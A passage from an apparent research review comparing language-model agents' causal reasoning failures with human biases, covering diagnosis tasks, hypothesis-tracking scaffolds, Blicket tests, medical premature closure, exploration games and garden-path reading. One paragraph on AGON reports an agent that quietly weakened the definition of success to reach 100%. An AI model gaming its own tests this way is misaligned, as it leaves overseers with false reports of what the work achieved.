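| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

With the predictions, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time, so they could find the decisive result in a long log. Without them, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern was much the same for logs written by Qwen 3.5. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty predicting how each candidate fault would affect the traits.

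The predictions came from the hidden wiring, though, so supplying them gave the models new information as well as saving them work. If the logs contained too little evidence to reconstruct the wiring, even a perfect reasoner would do worse without the predictions. With the log alone, Qwen named the exact fault from about 40 possibilities 77% of the time, which suggests that most logs contained enough evidence. But Qwen scored only 53% after being told that the fault was one of two, which should have made the task easier, so how the question was asked must also have affected the scores.

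The last two columns show that the choice of experiments also matters. GPT-4o found 9% of the faults from its own experiments and 37% from a set of logs, almost all of them from Opus. The number of experiments a given model runs may matter little, but some models evidently collect more useful evidence than others.

### Stubbornness or a missing comparison

Under Bayes' rule, how far a result should shift an agent towards a rival hypothesis depends on how likely the result was under each hypothesis. An agent that can't work out what the rival predicts can't tell how far to shift. If it expected 0.79 and measured 0.60, it may attribute the difference to noise or to a small error in its picture of the system. Its trace would then show unused evidence and an unchanged hypothesis, just as if it had refused to reconsider. Much apparent stubbornness may therefore be a failure to work out what a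 rival hypothesis predicts, which telling the agent to keep an open mind would not fix.

The results for Opus support this explanation. A fresh copy of Opus read the logs, which listed the experiments and results but none of the hypotheses Opus had formed during the original investigations. It found the fault 58% of the time, the same rate as in the original investigations. If attachment to an early hypothesis had caused most of the errors, the fresh copy should have done better. The comparison is rough, because the fresh copy could use only 1,024 tokens for its answer and a sample of 43 systems leaves a wide margin of error.

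Reluctance to abandon a hypothesis could still play a part. The models readily switched from hypotheses that researchers had assigned them a moment before, but they might be slower to give up one they had developed themselves over 20 experiments. Researchers could test this by pausing agents just before the diagnosis, showing some of them what the rival faults predict, and counting how many switch hypotheses.

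Agents in longer research projects also fail to notice when a result is strange. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control program that reported normal completion on all 1,280 attempts but never touched its target. According to the paper, the agent missed the problem because it had no model of what to expect. In another case, the success rate jumped from zero to 100% because the system had quietly weakened the definition of success. Better predictions would not prevent this, since the agent had changed the test instead of the hypothesis. These observations come from the team's own projects, and the team did not measure how often such failures occur.

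### Training, scaffolds and required contrasts

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the underlying model and want developers to train models on the reasoning process itself. In their analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools, accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. Neither scaffold kept track of rival hypotheses or calculated their predictions, so the 1.5% figure isn't evidence that one that did would fail.

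They also started some agents partway through an earlier run. In the ion and molecule identification tasks, starting with the first steps of a successful run helped little or not at all, while starting with the late steps of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less. They conclude that mistaken reasoning anchors the agent. In the ion task, however, replaying the failed steps also used up some of the limited sample, so the agent may have had too little left to correct the mistake.

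Another remedy would be to require contrasting experiments, such as making an agent both boost and block each suspected gene. Gogleva and colleagues did not test such a rule, but one of their comparison programs suggests it would not be enough. The program boosted and blocked every gene and knew the general formula for how genes respond, but not which genes regulate which. It predicted new experiments with 93% accuracy but scored only 10% on diagnosis. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a broader rule, that agents should mainly search for ways a claim could fail. An agent can do this well only if it can work out which results would count against the claim.

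In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that calculates what each hypothesis predicts. The agent writes each hypothesis as a causal model, a set of equations that a computer can run, and keeps six of them at a time. Before each experiment, the scaffold calculates a predicted result from every hypothesis, and the agent chooses an experiment on which the predictions differ most. The agent then revises the hypotheses whose predictions were wrong and checks the new versions against all the earlier results. In one simulated world, the agent first hypothesized that a force weakened in proportion to distance. This predicted too strong a force at middle distances, so the agent added a term that made the force fall off faster.

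On 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, the scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score for explaining the law from 51.6% to 75.1%. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 39.8% to 65.3%, about twice the gain from switching to GPT-5.5 without the scaffold. Four other add-on methods did not improve GPT-5.5's explanation score. Most scaffolds may therefore do little, as Ríos-García and colleagues found, while one that supplies the missing step helps a lot. The table shows the results when Zhao and colleagues removed parts of their scaffold.

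| Version, with GPT-5.5 | Explanation score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 75.1 |
| Free rewriting of the equations instead of targeted edits | 70.7 |
| One hypothesis instead of six | 63.3 |
| No scaffold | 51.6 |
| Hypotheses in words instead of equations | 48.2 |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5 |

Agents that kept several hypotheses in words did no better than agents with no scaffold, which fits the idea that agents need help working out predictions. Agents that wrote a single hypothesis as equations scored 12 points higher than those with no scaffold, so keeping rival hypotheses accounts for only part of the benefit. Writing equations may also have helped in other ways, such as making the final explanation more precise.

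The scaffold also worked on simulated gene networks, the task most like Gogleva and colleagues'. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the complete wiring in 18.5% of cases without the scaffold and 77.0% with it. However, these agents had to map a network rather than find a fault in one.

The two camps agree more than they first appear to. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 25,000 runs, likewise argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that scaffolding alone won't be enough. But besides training on simulators, they recommend that the agent keep a lasting record of its beliefs, update it after each experiment and use it to choose the next one. Zhao and colleagues' scaffold already does much of this.

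Such a record may help some models more than others. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's study, GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis in its registry, while GPT-5.4 mini left 36% open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

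## How the failures compare with human ones

A physician and a language model may both stop looking for other causes once a stomach infection seems likely. The physician may be rushing because twenty patients are waiting, while the model may be reproducing the usual reply to a question about a stomach ache. In that case, reducing the number of patients waiting would help only the physician. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar cause, as GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge about their own results in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025).

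Even comparing behaviour is difficult, because people and models need the same task and information, and similar incentives to do well. Wason told his students when an announced rule was wrong, but Jhaveri and colleagues never gave their models this feedback, so the two success rates aren't comparable. Researchers should also test people alongside the models instead of borrowing averages from older papers, whose participants may have had other instructions or stopped when they got bored. The model's training data should not include descriptions of the task. Few studies meet all these conditions.

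### Causes that work only together

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the Blicket test into a text game. Some of the objects in a room are blickets, and depending on the rule, a machine switches on when any blicket is on it or only when all of them are. Each object may or may not be a blicket and there are two possible rules, so a game with $n$ objects has $2^{n+1}$ possible explanations, or 512 for eight objects. The model could move one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets.

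Models did worse when the blickets had to work together (the combined rule) than when any one of them was enough. With eight objects, GPT-4o's tests left one or two explanations open on average when one blicket was enough, and about 40 under the combined rule. DeepSeek-R1 left about 65 open under the combined rule, roughly as many as random moves did. A program that always chose the most informative move found the answer every time, in about 13 steps under the combined rule and 15 under the other, so the combined rule isn't harder in itself. The models improved when given this program's observations instead of their own, which shows they had trouble choosing evidence. Most still made mistakes about combined causes, so they also had trouble interpreting it.

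GX-Chen and colleagues compared the models with people using a puzzle from earlier studies of children and adults. In one version, participants first see that no object switches the machine on alone but a certain pair does. They then see the same machine with new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B works alone, A and C together switch the machine on, and nobody tries C alone. C might be enough by itself, but if this machine needs a pair, A must be a blicket too. Four-year-olds tended to conclude that A was a blicket, while adults and most of the models tended to conclude that it wasn't.

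The adults' answer is an example of premature commitment because the first demonstration had already shown that this machine needed a combination. Without that demonstration, the same answer would have been a reasonable guess. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, children and adults both start out thinking combinations are less likely, so they differ in how much the evidence changes their view. The same pattern appeared among low-income families in Peru. Adults also settle too soon in other tasks. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* describes a "learning trap", in which the obvious choice leads to a wrong conclusion. Young children explored more than adults there and learned the true structure better.

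GX-Chen and colleagues also note that models stopped exploring sooner under the any-one rule, while children explored about equally under both rules. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), the children averaged 12.45 actions under the combined rule and 12.39 under the any-one rule. But stopping sooner can be sensible. Suppose two of four objects are blickets and a player tests each object alone. Under the any-one rule, two tests succeed and two fail, which identifies the blickets. Under the combined rule, all four tests fail, and 11 combinations of two or more objects remain possible. A player who starts this way therefore needs more tests under the combined rule, whether or not the player is biased.

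The adults in the older studies only watched someone else's demonstrations, while the models in the text game chose their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 102 adults and six models the same task, in which they chose their own tests with four objects. The researchers called the objects "nexioms" so that participants would not recognise the puzzle. The table shows how often the adults and each model found both the rule and the exact set of objects.

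| Participant | Any one is enough (%) | All needed together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46 | 4 |

Choosing their own tests helped the adults. Another 102 people each watched the tests chosen by one person in the first group, so they saw the same evidence. Under the combined rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests, and only 12% identified the right objects. Some of them may have been confused about which result belonged to which test.

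Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" humans. They had selected those people, six per rule, for their perfect scores, so no model could have scored higher. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded under the combined rule, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults (10.4 versus 11.2). The size of its lead is uncertain because its 24 games under each rule covered only six set-ups, each played four times.

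The adults who failed under the combined rule seem to have stopped early. The 51 adults who faced that rule averaged 9.6 tests and the 34 who succeeded averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed averaged about six, close to the 6.4 averaged by adults who faced the any-one rule. Those who failed may have mistaken a hard problem for an easy one, or they may have lost interest.

Models look less human on another causal task. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with human data from 2017 on questions about two independent causes of one effect. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each wet a lawn on 20% of days. If the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained is $0.2/0.36\approx 56\%$. On learning that the sprinkler was on, a reasoner should lower this to 20%. People typically lower it too little, and they also treat the two causes as connected. The paper reports that most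 models did neither. The people seemed to allow for causes that the question didn't mention, so they may not have been reasoning badly. The models followed the stated rules more strictly, which is an advantage only if the description is complete.

### Physicians and misleading cases

The best-known evidence on premature closure among physicians comes from Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005). They analysed 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of them in patients who died. Mistakes in thinking contributed to 74 of the errors. Premature closure was the most common of these mistakes, and lack of knowledge was rarely the problem.

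Graber and colleagues studied only known errors, which leave out the many early diagnoses that are right, so they could not measure how often physicians settle on a diagnosis early. The premature closure rates for language models are shares of all the test questions that called for caution. Comparing the human and model figures therefore can't show whether physicians or models are hastier.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) measured the effect of a first impression in ordinary medical practice, using about 108,000 emergency visits by US veterans who had heart failure and were short of breath. Both heart failure and a blood clot in the lung can cause breathlessness. In some cases, the note that staff wrote before the physician arrived gave heart failure as a reason for the visit. Physicians who received such a note were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot, compared with an average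 testing rate of 13.2%. Patients with and without such a note did not differ significantly in how often they turned out to have a clot over the next month, so the note does not seem to have been a good reason to test less.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tried a similar case on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All of the replies listed a clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the opening sentence mentioned coughing up blood, compared with 26% when it mentioned chronic lung disease. Wang and Redelmeier report that most of the biases they tested were larger than earlier studies had found in clinicians. But listing a diagnosis has no consequences for a model, while ordering a scan takes a physician's time and exposes the patient to radiation. The two results therefore show that first impressions can influence both models and physicians, but not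 that they influence models more. The models tested are also several generations old.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) gave physicians and models the same questions in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. Their test, mARC-QA, exploits the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method when the problem calls for a different one. Each question resembles a standard medical case but contains a detail that makes the standard answer wrong. The models, which included o1 and Gemini models, did worse than the physicians and were overconfident in their answers.

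Of the medical studies, this one compares models with physicians most directly, and it counts against the idea that models only repeat physicians' mistakes. But Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to catch models that match patterns from their training data. Questions designed to catch physicians, such as cases that resemble a patient they saw that morning, might reverse the ranking. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

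### Exploring an open-ended game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared language models with people on Little Alchemy 2, a game with no single right answer. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs of its 720 elements produce anything, so guessing at random soon stops working. The human data came from 29,493 players in an earlier study, and each model had 500 attempts.

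| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

In the study by Pan and colleagues, only the two models trained to reason at length, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did significantly better than people. The abstract names only o1 as an exception.

The comparison is uneven because people could stop whenever they liked. The players made 4.69 million attempts, or about 159 each, and 90% made fewer than 500. If most people discovered their 42 elements in far fewer attempts than the models had, the gap between people and the weaker models is larger than it looks, and some of the lead of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 comes from making more attempts. The models' training data may also have included some of the recipes, since players have published lists online.

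To find out how players chose, Pan and colleagues calculated two values for each element. Uncertainty is high for an element that the player has seldom used:

$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts and $t_e$ the number that used element $e$. An element the player has never tried scores three times as high as one used eight times. The other value, empowerment, estimates how many further discoveries an element makes possible. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People's choices depended on both values. Most models, apart from o1, gave empowerment almost no weight. At higher temperatures they tried more new combinations, but most of these produced nothing.

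Pan and colleagues base the claim in their title, that models think too fast, partly on an analysis of the layers inside Llama-3.1-70B. The model passes its input through 80 layers before producing each token. They found the strongest trace of the eventual choice at layer 1, of uncertainty at layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), and of empowerment at layer 72 (0.55). They infer that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment.

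This inference is weak. All 80 layers run before the model produces any output, so information from layer 72 can still change the choice. Pan and colleagues' intervention suggests that it did, because switching off the feature most linked to empowerment reduced the model's already small use of empowerment. The early trace of the choice may also just reflect how often the model had used each element, which predicts what it will pick next. The gap was much narrower in Llama-3.1-8B, where the choice was most visible at layer 15 of 32 and empowerment at layer 22.

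The analysis covers neither GPT-4o nor the two models that beat people, so it can't explain why those two did better. The written reasoning offers some evidence, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more than GPT-4o before each move and kept returning to its past attempts, but the two models differ in many other ways. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of "thinking too fast" remains unclear. The experiment shows that several models explored poorly and that two reasoning models did much better.

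### Shapes, textures and garden paths

People and machines can also rely on different cues. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape about 96% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, then a standard image network, was 22%. It rose to about 81% after the same network was trained on pictures with scrambled textures, so its reliance on texture was not built into its design.

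Later networks came closer to people. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported that a vision model with 22 billion parameters chose shape over texture 87% of the time. Burgert and colleagues (2025) questioned the original test, because forcing a choice between two cues doesn't show how much a network relies on either one. They removed cues one at a time and found that networks like ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. So image networks in general no longer fit the old description of preferring texture, and even the networks it was based on may not have fitted it well.

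People seem to commit more firmly than language models do to their first interpretation of a sentence. In the garden-path sentence "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, and find out only at "was" that somebody fed lamb to the girl. They spend over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed the lamb".

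One theory holds that the time it takes to read a word depends on the word's surprisal, $-\log_2 P(\text{word}\mid\text{context})$, which rises by one bit each time the word becomes half as likely. In ordinary text, each extra bit goes with about two more milliseconds of reading time. By GPT-2's estimates, the ambiguous version raises the surprisal of these words by about four bits, which predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds. A predicted delay of 300 milliseconds would require a rise of 150 bits, making the words about $10^{45}$ times less likely.

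Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether language models are less surprised because they keep more readings open. They used networks that build explicit grammatical readings of a sentence and can keep only the $k$ most probable ones. If $S_k$ is that set, the probability of the next word $w$ is roughly

$$P(w)\approx\sum_{s\in S_k}P(w\mid s)\,P(s)$$

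with the probabilities $P(s)$ rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the usual reading has a probability of 0.95 and makes "was" almost impossible, at 0.0001, while the correct reading has a probability of 0.05 and gives "was" 0.2. With both readings open, "was" has a probability of about 0.01 and a surprisal of 6.6 bits. With only the usual reading, the surprisal is 13.3 bits. At two milliseconds per bit, dropping the correct reading adds 13 milliseconds.

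Timkey and colleagues varied $k$, the number of readings kept open, from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer readings made the predicted delays longer, but they remained far shorter than people's, even when the researchers removed the correct reading by hand. The number of open readings therefore can't account for the gap. The researchers suggest that people need an additional process that surprisal doesn't measure, such as reanalysing the sentence.

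People may read more slowly because they are successfully correcting their first interpretation, but they don't always finish the correction. Christianson and colleagues (2001) had people read sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", and many still believed afterwards that Anna had dressed the baby. This mistake more closely resembles the memo that kept its tone for the board after the user had corrected the model. A model with low surprisal at "was" can still make this kind of mistake, because predicting a word and revising a draft are different tasks.

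### People and the urns

In the urn task, people can be too cautious in their estimates. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a version with urns of 70:30 and 30:70, in which 12 draws produce eight beads of one colour and four of the other. The matching urn then has a probability of

$$\frac{0.7^4}{0.7^4+0.3^4}\approx 0.97$$

but most people put it between 0.7 and 0.8. Edwards called this conservatism. Someone who underestimates the evidence in this way would tend to draw more beads than necessary.

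Even so, some people decide very quickly. Dudley and colleagues (2016) combined results from dozens of studies of the urn task and found that the odds of deciding after one or two beads were four to six times as high for people with psychosis as for healthy people. This difference between groups doesn't show that everyone who stops at two beads is making a mistake, because two matching beads can be enough.

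A fair version of the beads task for language models would need the same urns and a comparable penalty for each bead drawn. Without a penalty, a model has no reason to stop drawing, while a person may stop out of boredom. The task also appears in many psychology papers, so researchers would have to disguise it to keep a model from recognising it and calculating the answer with Bayes' rule. They could then use sampling loss and inference loss, the measures from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, to distinguish stopping too soon from misjudging the beads.

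The table brings together the human and model results for each failure, along with some of the results from earlier sections.

| Failure | People | Models | Measured together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a combined cause after choosing tests | 67% of adults found it | 4% to 92% found it | Yes |
| Missing a combined cause after watching a demonstration | Adults tended to miss it, four-year-olds did not | Most resembled adults | No, older human data |
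| Lowering the odds of one cause too little after learning of another | Typical | Absent in most models | No, older human data |
| Testing only where a rule should hold | 6 of 29 students were right at the first announcement | 6% to 73% found the rule with the basic prompt | No, and the rules differed |
| Premature closure in medicine | Most common thinking mistake in 100 diagnostic errors | 55% to 81% chose an option on MedQA after the right one was deleted | No |
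| Following a first impression in medicine | 4.6 points fewer tests for a clot | A clot listed in 26% or 100% of replies, depending on the opening | No |
| Giving the standard answer to an unusual medical case | Physicians did better | Models did worse and were overconfident | Yes |
| Exploring too narrowly | 42 elements | 9 to 177 elements | No, older human data |
| Choosing texture over shape | About 4% of choices | 78% for ResNet-50 in 2019, 13% for a large model in 2023 | Yes in 2019 |
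| Difficulty with garden-path sentences | Over 300 ms of delay | GPT-2's surprisal predicts about 8 ms | Yes, on the same sentences |
| Stopping too soon in the urn task | Four to six times the odds in psychosis | No matched result | No |
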